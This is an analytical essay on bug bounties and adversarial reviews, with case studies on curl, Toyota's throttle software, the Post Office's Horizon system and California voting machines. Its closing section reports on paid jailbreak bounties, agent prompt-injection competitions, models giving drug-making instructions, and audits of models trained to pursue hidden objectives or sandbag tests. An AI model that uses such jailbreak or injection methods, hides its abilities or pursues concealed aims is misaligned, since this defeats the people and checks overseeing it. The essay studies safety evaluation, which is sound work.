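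The maintainers of curl, a free program that countless devices use to transfer data, received many false, AI-generated reports in 2025. They asked reporters to disclose any use of AI, but most who used it soon stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work either, because they could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying bounties. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the payments for creating "too strong incentives" to report invented problems.

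The number of reports then rose. In April 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate in earlier years. But junk was no longer a problem, and the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports.

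Ending the payments probably discouraged some of the people who had been submitting junk. But the AI tools were also improving quickly, and curl had changed its reporting system twice in the meantime, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. Outsiders were now giving curl more confirmed vulnerabilities for free than they had when it paid. When searching takes so little effort, curiosity or the hope of public credit may be enough to motivate people.

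Google fared worse with a program that still paid. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty program for open-source software, which offered $100 to $31,337 per flaw. Google attributed the decision to a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had already complained in March about reports of invented or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Yet it had also spent much of the year praising AI tools for finding bugs that people had missed.

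Google was still receiving bad reports eight months after curl stopped paying, so better AI tools alone evidently didn't eliminate them. This makes it more likely that curl's decision helped, but the comparison covers only two programs, which may have different standards for a valid report.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Accurate reports can overwhelm a small team too. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, many of them long and detailed. If about 15% were real vulnerabilities, the team had to handle roughly one new vulnerability a week, as well as ordinary bugs that reporters had mistaken for vulnerabilities.

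Suppose a team can check 20 reports a month, and 15% of the reports it receives are real. It will confirm three vulnerabilities a month. If outsiders send 40 reports of the same quality each month, the team will still confirm three, and the other 20 reports, including three real vulnerabilities, will join the backlog. If the team instead gets 20 reports of which 30% are real, it will confirm six. When a team is already fully occupied, a higher share of real reports makes the software safer, but more reports of the same quality may not.

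In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the team caught up on neglected features and documentation, and that no emergency forced it to break the pause. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers, but no new ones signed up, which suggests that companies using curl weren't very worried.

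Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026* that only seven reports arrived in the first week of August, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability, which suggests that reporters had not saved up their discoveries during the pause. The pause seems to have done little harm, though Stenberg admitted that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. Stenberg's other security teams took no break and had no decline in reports over the same month.

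Fixing flaws is now a bottleneck, and larger rewards for finding them can't remove it. When Google suspended its open-source program, it suggested that hunters try its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements instead of reports. Paying for fixes seems sensible because a hunter has to understand a problem to supply a working fix, which should discourage careless reports. Maintainers still have to check that the fix is safe.

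### Breadth and depth

A bounty's greatest strength is the number and variety of people it can attract. Suppose a flaw involves an obscure feature, and each of 200 hunters has a 2% chance of finding it. If they search independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), compared with perhaps 40% for a hired tester. But if another flaw takes weeks of study to find, each hunter might have only a 0.05% chance, which gives the whole crowd about a 10% chance. The hired tester, who is paid for those weeks of study, could still have a 40% chance.

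The crowd's advantage shrinks if everyone searches the same way. Two hundred people who run the same AI model on the same code may send in two hundred versions of the same report. The figures from Chrome and Firefox mostly come from a time when hunters depended more on their own skills, so they may overstate the variety bounties attract today. They may also understate what a hired tester can do, since testers now have AI tools too.

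Companies can also use bounties to identify talented reviewers, which is hard to do from a résumé. SecurityWeek reports that Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had each hired at least three regular participants in their programs by 2013. A company that hires a successful participant can then pay them to work on problems that a bounty wouldn't reward.

Those problems often include deep design flaws. A hunter can prove that a website leaks passwords by showing the passwords. Proving that a system gives its administrators too much power is much harder, and the maker can reply that it intended the system to work that way. A consultant paid by the day can report such a weakness whether or not the client accepts it as a valid bug.

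A bounty is also a poor way to make sure that everything gets checked. Hunters go where they expect to earn the most for their time, so an unglamorous part of the system may get no attention. Finifter and colleagues expected bounties to work best for high-profile software, which suggests they would work less well for something like a hospital scheduling program. The software's maker can raise the reward for a neglected area, but if it needs proof that someone has looked there, it is better off hiring a tester.

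Restricted systems are the hardest case for bug bounties, because outsiders can find flaws only in what they can reach. Hack the Pentagon covered public websites. Few of its 1,410 participants could have tested a classified network or a breathalyzer that the maker refused to sell them. An owner can give selected hunters access after background checks, but each restriction leaves fewer people to search and makes the program more like an ordinary penetration test with a bonus for each flaw.

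## What did opposing experts find after a commissioned review?

Hackers found 138 flaws in the Pentagon's websites after penetration testers had already searched them. In public disputes about software, too, a company or regulator often commissions a review that finds little, and later someone with a different client finds much more. This happened with Toyota's throttle software, the British Post Office's accounting system and American voting machines. Nobody on the second team in the voting machine case stood to gain from failure, so the three cases are weaker evidence for adversarial reviewers than they appear.

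### NASA's search for a fault in Toyota's throttle

In the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Between 2000 and 2010, Toyota owners filed 3,054 reports of unintended acceleration with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Toyota recalled cars for loose floor mats and sticking pedals, but many complaints fitted neither explanation. In 2010 NHTSA paid NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

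NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) says the team had "unrestricted access" to the design, the engineers and the source code, and had six cars from owners who had complained. The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010 and focused on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose program had more than 280,000 lines of code. The reviewers worked at Toyota's premises in California and questioned its engineers through an interpreter.

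NASA had nothing to gain from finding a fault in Toyota's cars, but its approach was adversarial. The team presumed that the electronics had a flaw and tried to work out where it might be.

It did find a hardware fault, which nobody could have found by reading code. A tin whisker, a hair-thin metal crystal, had grown between two contacts in the accelerator pedal of a car whose owner had complained, and it partly short-circuited the pedal's sensors. In some conditions the car then responded jumpily and could reach full throttle without the safeguard that closes the throttle when the driver brakes. Releasing the accelerator always closed the throttle, so this fault alone couldn't explain a car that accelerated with nobody's foot on the pedal.

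NASA found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself, but warned in its report that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system." The US Department of Transportation announced that the two agencies had identified no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration, and Toyota hoped the study would end "unsupported speculation."

Road testing couldn't have settled whether software caused unintended acceleration. Drivers reported it about once every 1.4 billion miles, and Toyota had tested complete systems over 35 million miles. Even if software had caused every reported event, those tests would have had only about a 2.5% chance of including one.

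### Two mistaken beliefs about memory

Some computer memory stores extra bits to detect and correct bit flips, errors in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. NASA's report lists this protection among the Camry's defenses. But the main processor's memory didn't have it, according to Michael Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. Barr, an embedded software expert, reviewed the code for people suing Toyota. He writes that someone had told NASA the protection was there, and asks why Toyota let NASA go on believing it.

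The second mistake concerned the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. If the stack outgrows its space, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory. According to NASA's software appendix, Toyota used an automated tool to calculate that the stack would need at most 1,688 of its 4,096 bytes, or 41%. But the tool couldn't handle recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and Toyota's program did this in three places.

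NASA noticed the recursion and warned that it could exhaust the stack and corrupt memory, but traced only one of the three cases. Barr's team later calculated that the stack could fill to 94% before any recursion, leaving about 250 bytes free instead of the 2,400 implied by Toyota's figure. According to Barr, Toyota had left out about 350 functions and the operating system's use of the stack.

NASA also never received the code for a second chip, which monitored the main processor. Toyota didn't have that code either, because its supplier Denso had written it, and a Toyota engineer testified that Toyota didn't review the software's design.

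### What Barr's team added

According to *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), plaintiffs' lawyers contacted Barr about six months after NASA's report came out. From January 2012, Barr led seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland. They had about 18 months, covered several vehicle models, and got the code for the monitor chip. Barr's report was more than 800 pages long.

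The main processor ran 24 small programs called tasks. The operating system kept a record of which tasks should be running, and a single flipped bit in that record could stop a task. Toyota protected many important values by keeping a second copy for comparison, but Barr found that it kept no second copy of the operating system's record or the target throttle angle.

One task, called Task X in the slides, calculated the throttle angle and ran most of the safeguards against a runaway throttle. If it died, the throttle could stay open and those safeguards would stop running. In one test, a Camry with its cruise control set at 68 mph sped up to more than 90 mph after the task died, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the car failed to detect the task's death in at least one vehicle test.

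Like Base One in New Jersey, Barr counted violations of coding standards. NASA had checked some of the rules in MISRA-C, a standard for software in cars, and found more than 7,000 violations. Barr checked all the rules and found more than 80,000. These counts are weak evidence about safety, but Barr's team also showed what a specific failure would do to a moving car. Base One never demonstrated a comparable effect in a breathalyzer.

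The tests showed how a Camry behaves once Task X has died, but they didn't show a bug or a bit flip killing the task in ordinary driving. Barr admits in his slides that nobody could identify the specific defect behind the crash with complete certainty, and he blames Toyota for designing software that kept no record of its errors.

### A jury and a regulator disagree

As Bronstad reported in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (2013), Toyota asked a federal judge to strike Barr's report from the first of hundreds of cases, arguing that the plaintiffs were improperly introducing a new theory. One of Toyota's engineers testified that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important. Toyota's expert argued that the throttle had several layers of protection, including a check by the monitor chip that would cut the engine's power if the driver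 pressed or released the brake after Task X died.

Barr replied that if the driver was already braking when the task died, the check would do nothing until the driver lifted their foot completely off the brake. The theory therefore required a memory error in the right place while the driver was braking, and a driver who then never fully released the pedal. Barr thought this plausible because many people who pump the brakes don't lift their foot all the way.

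The dispute reached a jury in Oklahoma in October 2013, in *Bookout v. Toyota*. A Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing a passenger. Toyota blamed the driver. Koopman (2014), who also testified for the plaintiffs, points to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the driver had braked against an open throttle. The jury awarded $1.5 million for each victim and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard." Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

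NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) rejected a petition from a Corolla owner who had cited Barr's work. The agency noted that the National Research Council had endorsed its earlier decision to close its Toyota investigations. It rejected another petition in a Federal Register notice (2016) and said that nobody, including the experts who called the software defective, had identified a specific, reproducible way for the software to cause unintended acceleration.

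That second petition concerned a Lexus that had hit a building while parking. Its crash recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed and the brake on at the moment of impact. NHTSA concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal and then braked too late. The owner objected that the recorder got its pedal reading from the engine computer, which was the device under suspicion. NHTSA agreed that it did, but saw no evidence that software had corrupted the reading.

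Neither the jury nor NHTSA was an ideal adjudicator. The jury had to decide only what more likely than not caused one crash, with help from experts the parties had hired. NHTSA had a record to defend because it had examined Toyota's electronic throttles in three investigations and five petitions before NASA became involved. Barr offered to discuss the findings with NHTSA's defects office and got no reply, according to *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition* by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that has campaigned on the issue.

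Barr's team clearly found important weaknesses that NASA had missed. According to the slides, Toyota's expert had not rebutted the sections on memory protection or the stack. The evidence that those weaknesses caused crashes is much weaker, and the jury's verdict doesn't strengthen it. Even if Barr was right about *Bookout*, most complaints could have had other causes.

It is also hard to know how much Barr's motive contributed. Someone working against Toyota had more reason to doubt what its engineers said about memory, and could use sworn testimony to check it. But NASA might have caught both mistakes with another year. If a team has a 40% chance of finding a flaw in four months and keeps searching at the same rate, its chance of finding it within 18 months is 90%, with no change of motive.

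### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied and run by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who own most branches and run them as contractors, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Many said the shortfalls were not real, but the Post Office insisted the system was reliable and prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

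In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate the complaints. In its interim report in July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of systemic problems with the software, but it also mentioned two defects, affecting 76 branches, that the Post Office had disclosed to it. Second Sight became more critical as it studied individual cases, and complained that the Post Office was withholding documents. The Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015.

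The accounting firm Deloitte did a narrower review for the Post Office in 2014, reading documents about Horizon without testing the system. It still noticed that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts. This mattered a great deal to subpostmasters whom the Post Office held responsible for every entry. The Post Office didn't publish the report and went on denying that anyone could change branch accounts remotely.

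The commissioned reviewers had therefore noticed some of the most important problems. Their client decided how long they could spend, what they could see and who could read the results. A reviewer more motivated to find flaws would have struggled to do better under the same limits.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Their expert was Jason Coyne, and the Post Office's was Robert Worden. Through the case, both experts gained access to Fujitsu's records of known errors and of how its staff had dealt with them. *Second Joint Statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* (Coyne and Worden, 2019) includes a table of bugs with evidence of a financial effect on branches and marks where the two disagreed. The table has 29 entries, up from 22 in Coyne's earlier list. Both experts agreed they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies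 in branch accounts.

The two experts could examine the same records, so comparing them gives better evidence about motive than comparing Coyne with Second Sight. Worden worked for the owner and still accepted at least a dozen bugs, far more than the two in Second Sight's interim report. Better records seem to explain most of that increase, though motive may explain some of the range from 12 to 29.

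The experts disagreed more about the bugs' effects. Worden calculated that the bugs were too rare to account for more than a small part of the claimants' losses. The calculation treated the claimants' branches much like any others. But people had joined the lawsuit because their accounts had gone wrong, so a bug that hits one branch in a thousand can still explain a large share of the complaints.

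In December 2019 the High Court ruled for the subpostmasters. The judge, Peter Fraser, rejected Worden's calculation and held that bugs had created false shortfalls many times. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 replacement was only slightly better. The court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), issued with the ruling, lists the bugs and the years they affected branches. The first bug listed is a mismatch between receipts and payments, one of the two defects that the Post Office had disclosed to Second Sight six years earlier.

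Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, concluded that parties need a realistic case and careful expert evidence. They had represented the subpostmasters, so they were not neutral, but the judge also harshly criticised how the Post Office had fought the case.

In July 2025 Wyn Williams, the chair of a public inquiry, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, had known or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the organization had maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate. Fujitsu's support staff had also been finding and recording bugs for years, so Horizon is a poor test of whether auditors can find them. The subpostmasters had no way to make the system's owner disclose the bugs.

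### California's voting machines

In the early 2000s, American states commonly required voting machines to pass tests at a nationally approved laboratory. The vendor chose and paid the laboratory, and the results were usually confidential. One of these laboratories was SysTest, which Draeger later hired to review the Alcotest. The tests, which included a source code review, mainly checked whether a machine met federal standards. Machines that passed went into use across the country.

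In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered another review of the state's voting systems. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) said the aim was to learn whether the systems were secure, accurate, reliable and accessible. The reviewers would start with the manufacturers' documents and the federal test reports. Other teams would read the source code, attack the machines and check whether voters with disabilities could use them.

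The University of California ran the review under an agreement with the state. According to David Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Wagner led the work on documents and source code, and Matt Bishop led the red teams and the accessibility study. Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review* reported a plan for three teams of about seven people. They had roughly two months. Academics can build a reputation by breaking into voting machines, but these reviewers' pay didn't depend on it, and they had no client who would lose a case if the machines were sound.

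According to Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* (2008), five of the eight vendors Bowen asked for source code did not supply it. Four said they didn't plan to have systems running in California after the end of the year, and the fifth missed the deadline. Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia submitted theirs.

The reviewers found serious security flaws in all three systems. The team that read Diebold's code warned that malicious software could spread from one voting machine to a whole county's. The vendors objected that the reviewers had worked in a laboratory with access to the source code and without the seals, poll workers and procedures that protect a real election. This was a reasonable point about how likely an attack was, but a weaker argument against the existence of the flaws. Diebold could also hardly rely on keeping its code secret, because some of it had leaked onto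 the internet in 2003.

Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems and then restored it with conditions. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, if a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service, check all its votes by hand and reinstall its software before using it again. Bowen also withdrew approval from another vendor's system, InkaVote Plus, because the vendor had not complied with the review. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier had worried that vendors would learn to refuse cooperation if refusing had no consequences for them.

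The state was both the client and the adjudicator, as NHTSA was for Toyota. But an adjudicator's leniency or severity has more effect on what happens to the machines than on whether an attack is shown to work, because the red teams could demonstrate their attacks.

The reviewers did not need an adversarial motive to get these results. A public body in California hired capable people, gave them the code and told them to break the machines, and within two months they found flaws that the certification process had let through. This fits the Gujarat experiment, in which factory auditors reported far more violations under new rules on who chose, paid and checked them. However, California changed the payer, the instructions and the people at once, so a laboratory that still depended on vendors for income might have found many of the same flaws if the federal standards had required it to attack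 the machines.

Finding the flaws didn't ensure that vendors would fix them. Nextgov reported a year later that they weren't doing so aggressively.

### The advantages of coming second

The reviewers' conditions differed in almost every respect that might affect what they found.

| Review | Paid by | Main question | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota: NASA | Regulator | Could the electronics cause unintended acceleration? | Cars, engineers and the main processor's code | About 4 months on software |
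| Toyota: Barr | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Was the software defective, and did it cause this crash? | Both processors' code, sworn testimony and NASA's report | About 18 months |
| Horizon: Second Sight | Post Office | Did the subpostmasters' complaints have merit? | What the Post Office supplied | 2012 to 2015 |
| Horizon: Coyne | Subpostmasters | Could bugs create false shortfalls? | Fujitsu's error records | Until the 2019 trial |
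| Voting machines: laboratories | Vendors | Did the machines meet federal standards? | Machines and code | Varied |
| Voting machines: California | State | Could someone attack the machines? | Machines, code and the laboratories' reports | About 2 months |

The second reviewer usually knows where the first one looked. Barr's slides quote NASA's list of possible software failures and mark the ones that the later team found. NASA's unfinished work on recursion also gave that team an obvious place to continue. If NASA had gone second, it could have used Barr's report in the same way.

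Going second also makes a reviewer look better, as it did in Hack the Pentagon. Suppose two equally good reviewers each have a 60% chance of finding any given flaw, and a program has 50 flaws. The first finds 30, and the second, searching independently, finds 12 of the remaining 20. Whichever reviewer went second would be credited with finding 12 flaws that the other had missed.

Having a known failure to explain also helps experts find flaws. Barr had a fatal crash and Coyne had hundreds of disputed accounts. An engineer who knows that a car may have accelerated while the driver was braking can work backward to the few parts of the program that control the throttle. This makes the search more efficient, but it can also make an expert too ready to blame whatever fault turns up. California's reviewers had no particular failed election to explain, which makes their success more impressive in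 this respect.

The voting machine red teams also succeeded with less time. They had about half as long as NASA's software team and had to examine three systems. Attacking a voting machine may be easier than proving why a car accelerated, since a red team needs only one way in and can show that it works.

### The audits nobody hears about

A more basic reason to be careful with these stories is that people remember an audit that cleared a system that later failed, but have nothing to report when a cleared system works.

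Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw. Commissioned auditors catch 80 of the flaws, and the owners fix them quietly. The other 20 flawed systems pass, and five of them fail badly enough that someone sues and hires an adversarial reviewer. If that reviewer finds the flaw every time, the public record will contain five cases in which the adversarial reviewer found a flaw that the auditors missed, but it will omit the 80 flaws the auditors caught and the 900 sound systems they correctly passed.

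The record would look much the same if the adversaries were worse than the auditors. If they could find only 60% of serious flaws, for example, they would succeed in three of the five disputes. In the other two, the plaintiffs would probably drop the case or lose it, and everyone would assume the system had been sound. The public would hear about the three failed audits but not about the flaws the adversaries missed.

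The bias is probably smallest for the voting machines, because Bowen set out to examine the systems then approved in California, not just those with a notorious failure. All three systems her teams tested had serious flaws. The vendors who didn't take part may have had more to hide, or may just have been leaving the state. Either way, an unlucky choice of machines would not easily explain this result.

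Measuring how often commissioned audits miss something serious would require a second, equally long review of systems chosen at random from those that had passed. Splitting those reviews between adversaries and new commissioned auditors would also show how much of the benefit comes from motive rather than from a second look, which none of these three cases can show.

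## What happens when outsiders are paid to break AI systems?

Unlike the Post Office, AI developers often arrange a second review themselves by paying outsiders to attack models that their own staff have already tested. Some then publish how many people took part, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. But flaws in an AI model differ in kind from flaws in a breathalyzer and are harder to count.

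### Why a model's flaws are rates

The overflow in New Jersey's breathalyzer was a mistake in particular lines of code, and the same readings always produced the same wrong report. A language model has no line of code for each thing it does. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and it usually picks each word partly at random. It may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and answer it the hundredth time, so testers usually report how often it answers.

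If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. A tester in a hurry can therefore easily pass a model that a persistent attacker will probably break. Even 300 refusals in a row are only weak evidence that the model would refuse the same request in different words.

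There is often no agreed specification either. Everyone in *Chun* accepted that a machine should report the lowest acceptable reading, but the principles that AI developers write for their models can conflict. Anthropic describes a project that generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The researchers also found contradictions and ambiguities in the specification they assessed. An adjudicator may therefore have to decide what the rules require before deciding whether a model broke them.

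### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Most bounties on AI models avoid this problem by targeting behavior that almost everyone wants to prevent, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field, so it is much more useful to a criminal than one lucky answer.

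Anthropic built constitutional classifiers, separate AI programs that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. The company twice invited outsiders to break this defense. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty run through HackerOne, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of a public challenge.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
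|---|---|---|
| System | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A system covering only chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Time spent | About 4,720 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Goal | Detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | Detailed answers to eight forbidden questions |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

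The difference between finding no universal jailbreaks and finding one could be due to chance. If people in both programs found them at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, the bounty would have had about a 28% chance of producing none. The hours are also uncertain, because Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and participants' own reports. Their 90% confidence interval for the bounty is 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

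The bounty offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the model answered. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

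Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the target was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues justify the target by saying that making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. That is reassuring about beginners, who need help with every step. But someone who already knows nine of the steps needs only one answer and has a 60% chance of getting it, so Willison's objection seems right for attackers with some training.

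The researchers also concluded that the best reports had mostly exploited the grader instead of the defense, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. This isn't surprising, since participants were paid according to their scores. But Anthropic was judging attacks on its own product and had an interest in reaching this conclusion.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a deployment mistake that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, so it didn't count the report against the classifiers. That is fair if the question is whether the classifiers work, but a criminal would still have received the text. In breathalyzers, too, some of the worst faults were in how people set up and ran the machines.

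Defenses that work well against the attacks their designers thought of often fail against motivated outsiders who can keep adapting. Before the public challenge, Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against its improved system, and the system's classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In the challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days.

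It isn't clear how much the prize money motivated the entrants. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and the winning attempts came three or four days later. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to continue, or the entrants may have needed a week anyway.

Anthropic points out that the challenge made attacks easier than in real life. Entrants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try it out. The company also didn't repair weaknesses or investigate suspicious users during the week. But a determined criminal group could spend much longer than a week.

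Anthropic paid for both exercises, decided which attempts counted and wrote up the results. It could presumably have kept the bounty's results private. The public challenge's results would have been harder to withhold, since hundreds of people knew about the challenge and the winners had good reason to mention their success.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar bounties on dangerous questions about biology and, at first, chemistry. *Bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions on ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, and $10,000 for the first team to clear all ten with several different prompts. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept these prizes. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 but used only five questions.

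A jailbreak is much more likely to clear five questions than ten. If it has an 80% chance of working on each question independently, it will clear all five 33% of the time and all ten 11% of the time. A win on GPT-5.5's five questions therefore wouldn't show that the model was less safe than GPT-5, which had ten.

Paying only the first winner also gives most entrants little reason to search. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $25,000 can expect to earn $250 on average, which justifies a few hours' work at most. Anthropic's bounty, which increased the payout with each question answered, gave people more reason to report partial successes. OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial wins, but only at its discretion.

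In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Its announcement didn't report how earlier entrants had done, so outsiders can't tell whether the company raised the reward because nobody had claimed it or because somebody had and it wanted to find more flaws.

OpenAI pays the rewards, chooses who takes part and requires every participant to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for breathalyzer code, because a working jailbreak might help someone make a biological weapon. But an agreement that covers the results as well as the method also hides whether the safeguards work. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the share of questions they cleared without revealing how anyone did it.

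### Gray Swan's prize competitions

A developer's bounty tests its own models, while the security startup Gray Swan runs competitions that include models from many companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes one of the largest. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents built on 22 models break their instructions. The agents could use simulated tools in 44 settings, such as shopping or handling medical records.

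Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behavior the organizers targeted. Entrants succeeded in 12.7% of sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. The session success rate was 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent read, such as a web page.

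The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. That isn't the cost of finding a serious flaw, because some prizes rewarded the total number of breaks, so an entrant could gain by exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. In the OpenMRS study, a single weakness similarly set off dozens of alerts. Other prizes went to the first person to break each target, which encouraged entrants to try something new.

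The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most models failed on nearly every behavior within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models weren't consistently safer, and attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. So when one company buys a jailbreak under a nondisclosure agreement, its competitors may urgently need to know about it.

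Competitions like this have a more independent adjudicator than most bounties. An automated judge made the first decision, and experts from the British or American government's AI institute could review it if an entrant appealed. The models were also anonymous, so an entrant who disliked a company couldn't single out its products.

The UK institute sponsored the competition together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Anthropic's sponsorship might look suspicious because its models proved the most robust, but the makers of weaker models were sponsors too. Gray Swan and the institute wrote the paper. The competition included some unreleased models, and a developer that disliked the results could decline to supply such models again, even if it had no power to block the paper.

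The competitions have since become routine. Gray Swan built a contest on hidden instructions with the two governments' institutes and the major developers, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection's report on its own model, lists six rounds of it between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection was also helping to pay for a three-week public bounty on the agent software that customers use.

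### Rivals as reviewers

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models. A competitor should be a well-motivated reviewer because it may win customers if the other company's product looks dangerous. It also has skilled staff who know where such models tend to fail.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the companies tested for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation in simulated scenarios. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. Its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that models trained to reason before answering resisted jailbreaks better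 than ordinary chat models.

VentureBeat lists o4-mini among the models that resisted jailbreaks, while Techzine lists it among those that were too willing to help. Both could be correct, because a model can resist tricks and still agree to a harmful request that someone makes openly. Whether a model counts as safer therefore depends on which of these failure rates the tester measures.

Each company tested the other's models and published its own findings, so neither had sole control over what the public learned. But they had less incentive to attack each other than opposing parties in a lawsuit do. A company that exaggerated its rival's flaws could expect the same treatment in return, and both would lose if the public decided that all such models were dangerous. The tests still produced specific criticism of named products. They can't show whether the companies searched harder than a hired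 firm would have, because no hired firm ran the same tests.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic's blind auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), is more useful for studying access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

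Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. All four teams had the same task and no reason to protect the model, so a difference in motive is unlikely to explain the results.

The result is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a 25% chance it would be this one. The training data also contained clues to the aim, and training data would help less with a model whose developer hadn't planted anything. But the finding agrees with Goyal and colleagues' experiments, in which seeing inside a model was decisive for detecting some kinds of deception.

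However, more access doesn't guarantee success. In a later contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests. A second team could look inside the models but still couldn't reliably tell which ones had been trained this way.

Anthropic paid for its game and published the result, but it had little reason to suppress a failure because the model was never a product. A company that has auditors examine a model it is about to sell has much more to lose from publishing a failure.

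### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

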